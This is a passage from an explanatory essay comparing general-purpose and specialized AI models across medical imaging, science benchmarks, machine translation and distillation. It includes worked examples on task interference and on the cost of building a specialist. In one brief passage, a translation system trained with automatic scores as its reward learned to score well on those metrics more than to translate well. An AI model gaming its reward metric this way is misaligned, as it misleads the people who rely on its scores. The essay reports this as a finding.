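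Without adaptation, the medical models did better than the general models on some datasets, mainly those with the types of image they had trained on, but the advantage was not consistent across datasets or model families. Zhong and colleagues then adapted the general models to each task with a small amount of training. For diagnosis, they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. For answering questions about images, they trained the part that links images to text and a small set of added weights. After adaptation, the general models often matched or beat the best unadapted medical models.

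That comparison favors the general models because they had been given examples of the task. But it reflects a choice hospitals face between using a medical model as it is and adapting a general one to local data. In a more even test, Zhong and colleagues adapted both kinds of model to types of image that were rare or absent in the medical models' pretraining data. The general models often did as well or better. Medical pretraining seems to have improved performance on familiar types of image but not on medical images in general.

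Even among models for pathologists' images of cells and tissue, some are broader than others. In *Do Foundation Models Truly Outperform Domain-Specific Models?*, Rabah and Serag (2026) compared seven models trained on many kinds of pathology image with three trained on a single kind. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On blood cells, the narrow model DINOBloom scored 0.990 to 0.999 across datasets, level with or slightly ahead of the leading broad models. On prostate cancer, the broad model UNI2-h scored 0.956 to 0.977, consistently ahead of the narrow HistoEncoder, which scored 0.908 to 0.964.

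Rabah and Serag suggest that a narrow model does well on blood cells because they look distinctive. A prostate sample is a slice of tissue, so a model can plausibly learn something useful about it from slices of other organs. All ten models do only pathology, so they are all specialized compared with a chatbot. The results concern how broad a specialty should be, which apparently depends on how much the training data from related areas has in common with the target samples.

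General models have a larger lead in interpreting laboratory data. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, wrote 1,116 questions about experimental results, such as spectra, gels and microscope images, in chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9%. Han and colleagues counted Claude models' refusals to answer questions about viruses and other pathogens as errors, which may have slightly lowered the general average.

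All four specialized models in the comparison come from a single series, Intern from Shanghai AI Laboratory, because few other science models can process images. Han and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models in the test. The general group includes the newest and most expensive models from the leading developers, so its lead could have little to do with being general-purpose.

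One of the four specialized models, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion weights, so a small total size cannot explain its place in the weaker group. Its developers describe it as a generalist, and it far outscored the biology specialist, Biology-Instruction, in predicting protein fluorescence. The two studies therefore classify the same model in opposite ways, though both results favor generalists.

The fluorescence result is weaker evidence for breadth than the gap suggests. The specialist scored so low that it had evidently barely learned the task, and the two models saw the data in different forms. *Intern-S1-Pro* expected interference between scientific records and ordinary text, so it rewrote tables as sentences and gave the model dozens of differently worded instructions for the same concept. It also argues that a model covering many sciences has to be very large, so in its design greater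 breadth always comes with greater size.

### Separating breadth from size and age

General models could be scoring higher because broad training teaches them things that specialized models miss, or because they are larger and newer than the models they are compared with. Most of the comparisons with the biggest gaps fit both explanations. GPT-4 differed from BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 in much more than breadth, and the science tests have the same problem. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical models did no better than several general ones, but the paper cautions that this does not show medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation and training scale.

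Model size and age account for part of the gap. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of tasks based on real clinical text, most medical models also scored below their general counterparts. *BRIDGE* attributes this partly to the outdated models they were built on and partly to their training on journal literature, which differs from the patient records used in the tasks. Larger models consistently did better than smaller ones.

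Three of the comparisons covered so far match the models closely enough in size and generation to help distinguish the two explanations. Zhong and colleagues found that medical models had an inconsistent advantage on familiar types of image. Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the exact models they were built from, and the medical versions lost more often than they won. Malaquias Junior and colleagues also held the amount of extra training equal, and in their tests the specialized models won at every size. None of the three shows a consistent advantage for the general model in the specialist's field, so greater size and newer training probably explain much of the general models' lead in the unmatched tests.

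But nearly all the specialized models in these three comparisons began as general ones. The comparisons measure the effect of adding specialized training to broad training, so they can't show how a model would perform without the broad training. BloombergGPT didn't test that either, because almost half of its training text was general. A direct test would train two large models from scratch with equal compute, one on medical text alone and one on text of all kinds. There may not be enough medical text to do this at the scale of the leading general models.

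The age of a specialized model matters to a buyer, even if it isn't evidence of the value of breadth. Specializing a model takes time, and the leading developers may release a better general model before the work is finished. The developer of the specialized model can start again from a newer base, but has to repeat the tuning and medical testing each time. Retrieval avoids some of this work, because a company can keep its collection of journals and change the model that uses them.

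## Machine translation: when languages in one model help or harm each other

Translation is useful for studying interference because each language is a distinct task, and researchers can add languages to a model a few at a time. Developers have also built three kinds of translation system: a separate model for each pair of languages, one model for about a hundred languages, and general language models that translate as one of many skills.

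Building a separate model for each translation direction quickly becomes impractical as languages are added. With $n$ languages there are $n(n-1)$ directions, or 10,506 for 103 languages. Translating through English cuts that to 204, but text going between two other languages must then be translated twice. Under either approach, many languages have few translated sentences to learn from.

Aharoni, Johnson and Firat (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a single model to translate 102 languages to and from English, using up to a million example sentences per translation direction. It outperformed strong models built for one language pair. The limit on data probably helped the shared model, because no language had enough examples to train a very good model by itself.

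A few months later, a team at Google worked without such a limit. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) used more than 25 billion examples in 103 languages, an average of over 240 million per language, though the distribution was very uneven. Translation improved significantly for languages with little data, which researchers call low-resource. For languages with a lot of data, smaller versions of the shared network did worse than the two-language models, and the larger version the team then needed only matched them.

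Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a model that learned to represent text in a hundred languages but did not translate it. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, they kept the model's size fixed and added languages. At first the low-resource languages benefited, but past a certain point overall performance fell. They called this the *curse of multilinguality* and found that a larger model eased it.

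### Why sharing helps with little data and hurts with a lot

A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose each of two tasks is to estimate one number, and the two true numbers differ by 0.2. Each task has $n$ measurements, with noise of variance 1. The error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true number.

Averaging each task's own measurements gives an error of $1/n$. Pooling all $2n$ measurements into one estimate halves the part of the error that comes from noise. But the pooled estimate settles around the midpoint, 0.1 away from both true values, which adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ no matter how much data there is:

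$$\text{separate} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{pooled} = \frac{1}{2n} + 0.01$$

With 10 measurements per task, pooling has an error of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for treating the tasks separately. With 1,000, pooling is worse, with an error of 0.0105 compared with 0.001. The two methods have equal error at 50. More generally, for two tasks that are $\delta$ apart, the break-even point is $n = 2/\delta^2$ measurements per task, so halving the difference between the tasks quadruples the amount of data at which pooling stops helping.

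Pooling fails at 1,000 measurements because the model has only one number to represent two different values. We can fix this by adding a second number, $b$, and a marker $z$ that is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. The estimate becomes $a + bz$, which can match both true values exactly. But if we fit $a$ and $b$ freely, we get the two separate estimates back, which removes the conflict between the tasks and also the benefit of sharing.

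A compromise does better than either. We can measure the difference between the tasks and use only a fraction of it, $\delta^2/(\delta^2 + 2/n)$, which is small when data are scarce and close to 1 when they are plentiful.

| Measurements per task | Separate estimates | One pooled estimate | Shared model with a marker, best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
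| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.01050 | 0.00098 |

The shared model with a marker has the lowest error in every row. This is a best case, since the right fraction depends on the true gap, which a real learner has to estimate. Still, the two tasks differ by the same amount in the third and last columns, and the interference went away in the last because the model had enough *capacity*, the range of things its parameters can represent.

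Translation models use markers too. T5 uses a prefix, "translate English to German", and Google's multilingual systems put a token naming the target language in the input. But a network needs weights to act on the marker. One extra number was enough in the example, whereas the vocabulary and grammar of a hundred languages need more weights than a small network has. Some developers make room by routing languages to different experts within a model.

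### When two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions

Researchers can also look for interference during training. A task's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that task's loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Two tasks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have a *gradient conflict* if the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

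$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|} < 0$$

A small step along one task's own downhill direction then makes the other task worse.

In the earlier example of the pooled estimate, suppose the true values are 0 and 0.2 and the loss is half the squared error. If the estimate starts at 1, both gradients point the same way, and training on either task helps both. Once the estimate lies between 0 and 0.2, the gradients point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and no step can help both tasks.

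With the marker added, the gradients at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$ are $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, -0.1)$, with a cosine of about −0.71. They clearly conflict, yet ordinary training on the sum of the two losses would raise $b$ and eventually fit both tasks perfectly. So a negative cosine is evidence that a small gradient step for one task would increase the other's loss, but one model may still be able to do both.

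In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed PCGrad, a method that removes conflicts between tasks' gradients at each training step.

1. Compute each task's gradient separately.
2. Take a copy of one task's gradient, $g_i$, and compare it with the original gradient $g_j$ of every other task, in random order.
3. If $g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative, subtract the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$, replacing $g_i$ with $g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$. Otherwise leave $g_i$ alone.
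4. Do the same for every task, add up the altered gradients, and update the weights with the sum.

In the example with the marker, the first gradient becomes $(0.05, -0.05)$ and the second becomes $(0, -0.1)$. A small step against their sum, $(0.05, -0.15)$, lowers both losses. A small step against the sum of the original gradients, $(0, -0.1)$, leaves the first task's loss essentially unchanged.

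Without the marker, though, projection removes both gradients, and training stops at whatever value the estimate has between 0 and 0.2. Projection can improve how a model's existing weights are trained, but it can't add weights the model lacks.

Yu and colleagues reported gains on image tasks and in simulated robot control. Two replies in 2022 argued that simpler training does as well if researchers tune it properly. For *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added up the tasks' losses and used standard techniques to prevent overfitting and stabilize training. This matched or beat PCGrad and similar methods. For *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues tried many weightings of the losses on vision and language tasks, including translation, and found that the more elaborate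 methods did no better than well-tuned weighted sums.

The simpler approach is also cheaper, because PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each task and a weighted sum needs only one. In multilingual training, each language's share of the data already acts as its weight. But someone still has to choose the weights, and in a model that is short of capacity, giving Swahili more means giving French less. (DeepSeek met similar interference in reinforcement learning and trained separate specialists before merging them.)

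### How much room a new language needs

If more sophisticated gradient methods add little, a developer who wants more languages needs more capacity or more data. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of each is needed, using 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. These models predict text rather than translate it, so the results concern how well languages share a network, which is only part of translating well.

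They predict a model's loss on a given target language with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no model could remove, $N$ is the number of weights, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs. The new part is $D_{\text{eff}}$, the effective amount of data:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

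$D_t$ is the number of training tokens in the target language. The sum covers the three languages that most often accompany it in the training mixtures, and $D_{\text{other}}$ covers everything else. Each $\tau$ converts tokens in other languages into an equivalent number in the target language, so if $\tau$ is 0.1, ten tokens in the other language count as one. The function $S$ counts the first pass through a text in full and each later pass for less. However often $U$ unique tokens are repeated, they count as no more than $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$ tokens, where $\lambda$ is another fitted constant.

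Longpre and colleagues tested their formula on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. It explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 70% for the best earlier formula. When they treated all languages other than the target as one group, their formula explained only 66%, so it matters which languages a model learns alongside the target, as well as how many tokens those languages contribute.

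To measure the effect of one language on another, they first trained a model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens. Then they counted how many tokens a model trained half on each language needed to reach the same loss in the target. The transfer score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

where $d$ is 42 billion and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the two-language model's count. A model that needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, scores zero, because the second language neither helped nor harmed. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 to 105 billion. The team measured 80 pairs directly, using models with 2 billion weights, and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training measurements.

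Related languages helped each other, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, more than any other language. Urdu and Pashto had significant interference with every language. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same family, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from shared pieces of words. Pairs with the same script still averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so a typical pair apparently interferes.

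How much one language helped another also did not predict how much it was helped in return (the correlation across all pairs was −0.11). French and Spanish benefited each other about equally, but the effects between Chinese and Farsi were very unequal.

These scores combine two effects, because a second language adds information but also takes up room in the network. Longpre and colleagues separated them with a second formula, for a model that gives equal shares of its training to $K$ languages:

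$$L = L_{\infty} + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

The estimates were $\phi = 0.11$, meaning that adding languages worsens the shortage of weights, and $\psi = -0.04$, meaning that each language needs slightly less data of its own. The curse of multilinguality is therefore mild, and positive transfer offsets part of it. Enlarging the model reduced the penalty more than adding tokens did.

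To cover $r$ times as many languages without increasing the loss, a developer needs to multiply the model's size by $r^{\phi/\alpha}$ and the total data by $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. Covering four times as many languages requires 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the tokens, which is 32% fewer tokens per language.

Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of training data, so it rises by a factor of about 3.84. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would raise it by a factor of 4. Sharing one model therefore saves an estimated 4% of the training compute, which is too little to be sure of given the uncertainty in the fit. It saves more storage, since the shared model has 1.4 times the original number of weights and four separate models would have four times. But the shared model takes more compute to run, because every token passes through a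 network that is 40% larger.

This comparison applies to languages with plenty of text. Longpre and colleagues left repetition out of the second formula, so it doesn't account for the difficulty a language faces when it runs out of new text. The pooling example would predict that such languages benefit most from sharing.

The last experiment by Longpre and colleagues does vary the amount of training, and the result looks much like the pooling example. A developer building a model for one language can start from scratch or continue training a model that already covers many. The researchers continued from a model trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages. For models with 2 billion weights, this worked better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook the continued ones after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers leave the reason to future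 work. Their count excludes the trillion tokens of earlier training, which is reasonable if someone else has already trained the multilingual model.

Tencent expanded its translation models from 38 languages to 102 between the second and third generations without making them larger. According to *Hy-MT3*, the largest model's score on translation between Chinese and 64 newly covered languages rose from 63.89 to 91.52. Its scores on 33 widely used languages also rose, including from 92.06 to 94.82 for pairs with English but not Chinese. The smallest model, with 1.8 billion weights, improved on those 33 languages too.

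Adding 64 languages did not visibly harm translation for the languages already covered, but Tencent changed much else in the training at the same time, and those languages might have improved more without the additions. Model size still mattered. In translation between Chinese and other languages, the smallest model scored 8 points below the largest for the 33 widely used languages and 18 points below it for the newly covered ones.

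### How general models rank against translation systems

A general language model shares its weights among even more tasks, including programming and medicine. If these tasks mostly interfered with one another, the model should translate worse than a system built for translation. The best public test of this is the general translation task at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organizers collect new source texts each year and pay people to judge the results.

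*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organizers collected translations from language models and online services for the other 24. The organizers chose difficult texts where they could. Annotators judged translations in 16 language pairs, and for 14 of these pairs they marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

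Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group of systems for 14 of the 16 pairs. The table gives the human scores for a selection of translations from English.

| Target language | Best general model | Best submitted system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | Algharb, 90.0 | 87.3 |
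| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | Wenyiil, 72.6 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | Erlendur, 68.3 | 87.5 |
| Chinese | Claude 4, 86.9 | Algharb, 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | IRB-MT, 51.9 | 78.5 |

Chinese was the only pair in which a submitted system ranked first outright, and Gemini ranked much lower, with a score of 83.8. Submitted systems were statistically tied with Gemini in Ukrainian, Italian and Korean. In five pairs, including Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, the human translation beat every system. But human translations into Russian and Czech scored below the best systems, and the organizers acknowledge that the annotators' stylistic preferences may be part of the reason.

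Gemini wrote out its reasoning before translating, and Kocmi and colleagues could not tell how much that helped. Some of these researchers work for companies with systems in the ranking, including Google and Cohere. Most participants built their systems on language models, usually by fine-tuning one, so the contest was largely between general models and specialized versions of other, often smaller, general models.

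Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialized system, ranked first in all but one language pair by automatic scores, but human annotators put it below the best systems in most of them. Its developers had used automatic scores as a reward in training, which probably taught it to score well on the metrics more than to translate well, much as with TranslateGemma.

The Canadian company Cohere provides a closer comparison, because the ranking included both its general model, Command A, and the version it submitted for translation. Annotators scored both in eight language pairs. The translation version scored higher in six, by as much as 6.2 points in English to Czech, though some differences were tiny. In Egyptian Arabic it scored 34.6, compared with 74.0 for the general model. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect, which is probably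 why the translation version scored so low. Tuning a model to translate well in general can evidently make it worse at a language variety the tuning neglected.

Narrow coverage caused another very low score in Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, where Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.7 and Gemini scored 94.9. Gemini also led in Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, but scored only 9.8. Systems often produced Swahili instead, and Kocmi and colleagues call the output largely unusable. The human translation scored only 9.6 and the annotators rarely agreed, so the low Maasai scores may reflect problems with the judging as well as the translations.

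Tencent has scored newer models on the 2026 test set, using AI graders instead of human annotators. Without written reasoning, the general models Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 86.88 and 85.86, just ahead of *Hy-MT3*'s largest model at 85.63. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-Max reached 91.34. Tencent's model did better on translation between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan, Uyghur and Cantonese. Without reasoning, no general model matched its 83.85. With reasoning, several scored above 90, but on the second automatic measure only GPT-6.1-Sol beat Tencent's model, by 71.80 to 70.17, and Claude Opus 5.5 tied with it. Tencent ran these tests itself and chose which languages to include. Even so, it makes sense for a specialist to do best on languages that most developers of general models have little reason to prioritize.

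Tencent's test left out Ladin and Ligurian, both spoken in northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Scandinavia. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) had announced all three as new target languages for 2026. Models have very little text in these languages to learn from, and some entrants went back to the hand-coded expertise that Sutton argued against. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a system for Northern Sámi and English built by combining dictionaries and translating rules, and another that gives a language model explicit linguistic knowledge.

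## Distillation: turning a general model into a small specialist

Developers now make many small specialists by distilling large general models. For example, Google used translations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to train TranslateGemma. The small models cost less to run, so the method appeals most to companies that need one narrow job done very often.

### What a teacher's probabilities add

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the version of the method that most later work builds on. A network that chooses among several answers first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each one, then converts the scores into probabilities:

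$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher gives a photo of a BMW a score of 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot".

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $T = 1$ | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $T = 4$ | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

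With only the correct label for an image of a BMW, "garbage truck" and "carrot" count as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, but at a temperature of 1 the probabilities of those two answers are so small that a student would learn little from them. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature during training to make them larger.

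1. Run the teacher on each training example and record its probabilities at a raised temperature. These are the *soft targets*.
2. Run the student on the same example at the same temperature, and measure how far its probabilities are from the soft targets.
3. If the correct answer is known, add a smaller penalty for the student's ordinary loss on that answer, at a temperature of 1.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the total. After training, use the student at a temperature of 1.

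The student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability, $q$ the student's, $y$ the correct answer and $\lambda$ a small weight. Gradients from the soft targets shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ cancels this, so that changing the temperature doesn't upset the balance between the two terms.

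One student might give the BMW photo exactly the teacher's scores, while another swaps the scores for truck and carrot. Both give "BMW" a probability of 0.9975, so their losses on the correct label are identical. At a temperature of 4, the sum in the first term is 0.680 for the student that matches the teacher and 0.788 for the other. At a temperature of 1, the two sums would differ by only 0.01.

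Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the team removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. After the team adjusted one number to correct the small network's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

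Soft targets also reduce the amount of data a student needs. With 3% of the training data for a speech recognizer, a network trained on correct labels classified 44.5% of the sound frames correctly, and one trained on soft targets classified 57.0%. Training on all the data gave 58.9%. The teacher had seen all the data, so its student benefited indirectly from the other 97%.

A language model acting as teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. Outside developers often can't get these probabilities, so they fine-tune the student on text the teacher has written. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn that a student can copy a teacher's style closely and still lack its competence. The teacher's text also doesn't show the student how to continue after a mistake the teacher would not have made.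 On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher grade the student's own text.

### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

Distillation can use a teacher model's rationales as well as its answers. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to generate an answer and a short rationale for each example. They then trained small T5 models to produce the answer and the rationale as separate tasks, adding the two losses. The trained student could output the answer alone, so the rationales added no computation when it was used.

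On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, a T5 with 770 million weights beat PaLM after learning to write answers and rationales as separate tasks, using 80% of the available examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same T5 struggled to match PaLM even with all the examples. Separating the tasks was important, since a smaller T5 scored 49.58 that way, 43.50 when it had to write the rationale and answer as one output, and 43.58 with no rationales. PaLM was not fine-tuned, though, and had only about ten examples in its prompt.

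Reasoning models made the explanations much longer. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large general model to reason at length, then used it to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on them. The company also applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether a small model could learn the same skills without a teacher.

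| Test (% correct) | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

These figures leave out the cost of training the teacher, which a developer can spread over any number of students. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model produced no meaningful gains, because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning did work on a 7B Qwen model that already specialized in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

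*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how many problems a 7B model could solve at least once, given many attempts. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation let the model solve problems that its base model could not, apparently by introducing new ways of reasoning.

The gains were uneven in the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights. It solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o, a large general model that answers without long reasoning. But it answered 33.8% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o.

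A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and found that the student's loss follows

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from. $A$, $B$ and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor $g$ reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate and grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have learned alone. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second. Past some point, improving the teacher further makes the student worse.

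Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training matches distillation once the student has enough data and compute. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that depends on its size, and if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a teacher would have to be trained to make just one student, it is more efficient to use that compute to train the student directly. These experiments used general web text, but the same reasoning probably applies to narrow tasks, where distilling a specialist takes little compute largely because the general model has already been trained.

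### Small tuned models against frontier models

Radiologists write their findings as free text, which researchers must convert into labels before they can count cases. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 2,000 head-scan reports by how recent the bleeding was, then fine-tuned the 12B version of Gemma 3 on those labels. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The tuned model scored 0.845, GPT-4o scored 0.850 and untuned Gemma scored 0.667.

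With only 100 reports, the test could have missed a modest difference between student and teacher. The student also shared its teacher's weaknesses. Both scored below 0.5 on old bleeding, although the test contained only six such cases. Students trained on reports invented by GPT-4o, rather than real ones, did no better than the untuned model.

*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested general models newer than GPT-4o on recognizing posts from an anxiety forum among posts from forums about depression, bipolar disorder and suicide. Without training for the task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806. A 3B model that the researchers had tuned scored 0.812, so whether it beat a general model depended on which one it was compared with. A BERT-style model with only 110 million weights scored higher than the 3B model, at 0.831.

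About 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the condition names from all the posts, the tuned 3B model lost 25.4 points out of 100, more than any other model they tested, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 8.6. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the small model to rely on those names. That would be a serious flaw in a screening tool, which is most useful for people who have not yet named their condition. General models can also do well on one dataset and badly on another, as *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) found with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

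Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop report a larger lead for a specialist in *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, from the University of Cambridge's business school. A small model for classifying regulatory documents beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 16 percentage points on anti-money-laundering rules and by 21 points on cryptocurrency rules. They describe the model as their own, so the test results come from the project that built it. They call the 16-point lead a 38% relative gain, which implies scores of roughly 58 and 42.

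With a score of 58, the classifier still makes many mistakes, and Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop recommend using it alongside human reviewers. They estimate that it costs one eightieth as much to run as the general models. Much of its advantage probably comes from training on the task's own categories. When they tested a broader version of the classifier on categories absent from its training data, it scored 0.38, compared with 0.31 for an untuned open model.

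### The case for small models in agents

If small specialists can match general models on narrow tasks, a system that breaks its work into such tasks could use specialists for most of them. Belcak and colleagues (2025) make this argument about agents in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. Agents are systems in which a language model works through a job in several steps and calls software tools. The paper defines a small model as one that can serve one user from an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion weights.

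An agent's instructions confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, such as pulling a date out of an email. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model tuned for that part would be good enough, and that it could learn to write only in the format the surrounding software accepts. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The agent's calls to the general model can also serve as training data. A developer can record them, remove private information, group similar requests and fine-tune a small model on each group, which typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

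"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" examines three open-source agents and estimates that specialized small models could handle 60%, 40% and 70% of the agents' model calls, respectively. These estimates are judgments based on what each agent uses its model for. The paper does not test them by swapping in smaller models.

Belcak and colleagues also discuss the objection that larger models of the same generation understand language better, so they might do better even on a narrow task. They reply that developers can fine-tune the small model, let it reason for longer and give it only simple pieces of the problem. But developers can also fine-tune a large model, and something has to break the problem into pieces. In one of the paper's designs, a large general model does this. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that favors small models as the default,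 likewise keeps large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgments and very long documents.

A harder objection is that general models benefit from scale. A company that serves one general model to thousands of customers can keep its processors busy, while a specialized model with one customer may sit idle for much of the day and still need staff to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that this depends on the case and consider the question open. They also concede that large models might stay dominant simply because the industry has invested so much in serving them.

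Some of the evidence for small models comes from general-purpose ones, so it doesn't support specialization. In *AgentFloor* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 26B completed about 60% of a set of tool-use tasks, the same as GPT-5. It was about 15 times cheaper per completed task on a desktop Mac and about 3 times cheaper on a rented cloud processor. Because Gemma 4 is a general model, a buyer could get these savings without training anything.

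### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a specialist costs $F$ to make and $c_s$ per query, and a generalist costs $c_g$ per query. The specialist has paid for itself after

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_g - c_s}$$

queries. As an illustration, let the specialist cost $20,000 to make and $0.0005 per query, and let the generalist cost $0.01 per query. The break-even point is then $20{,}000 / 0.0095$, or about 2.1 million queries. A company with 200,000 queries a month would reach it in ten and a half months. If the generalist is cheaper, it takes longer.

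| Generalist's price per query | Queries needed to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|
| $0.01 | 2.1 million |
| $0.005 | 4.4 million |
| $0.001 | 40 million |
| $0.0005 or less | never |

If the generalist starts at $0.01 and its price falls steadily, halving every year, the same company would need about 17 months to recover its money. A company with fewer than about 1.7 million queries a year would never recover its money, because the generalist would become as cheap as the specialist before the company broke even.

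Frequent replacement has a similar effect. If the company has to rebuild its specialist from scratch after a year, it saves $2,800 at constant prices but loses about $3,900 if the generalist's price is halving. But general models get replaced too. Mansuri and colleagues point out that providers withdraw old versions within months, so a hospital has to validate the new one. A hospital that owns its specialist can leave it unchanged, so the cost of repeated validation should be counted as part of the cost of using a generalist.

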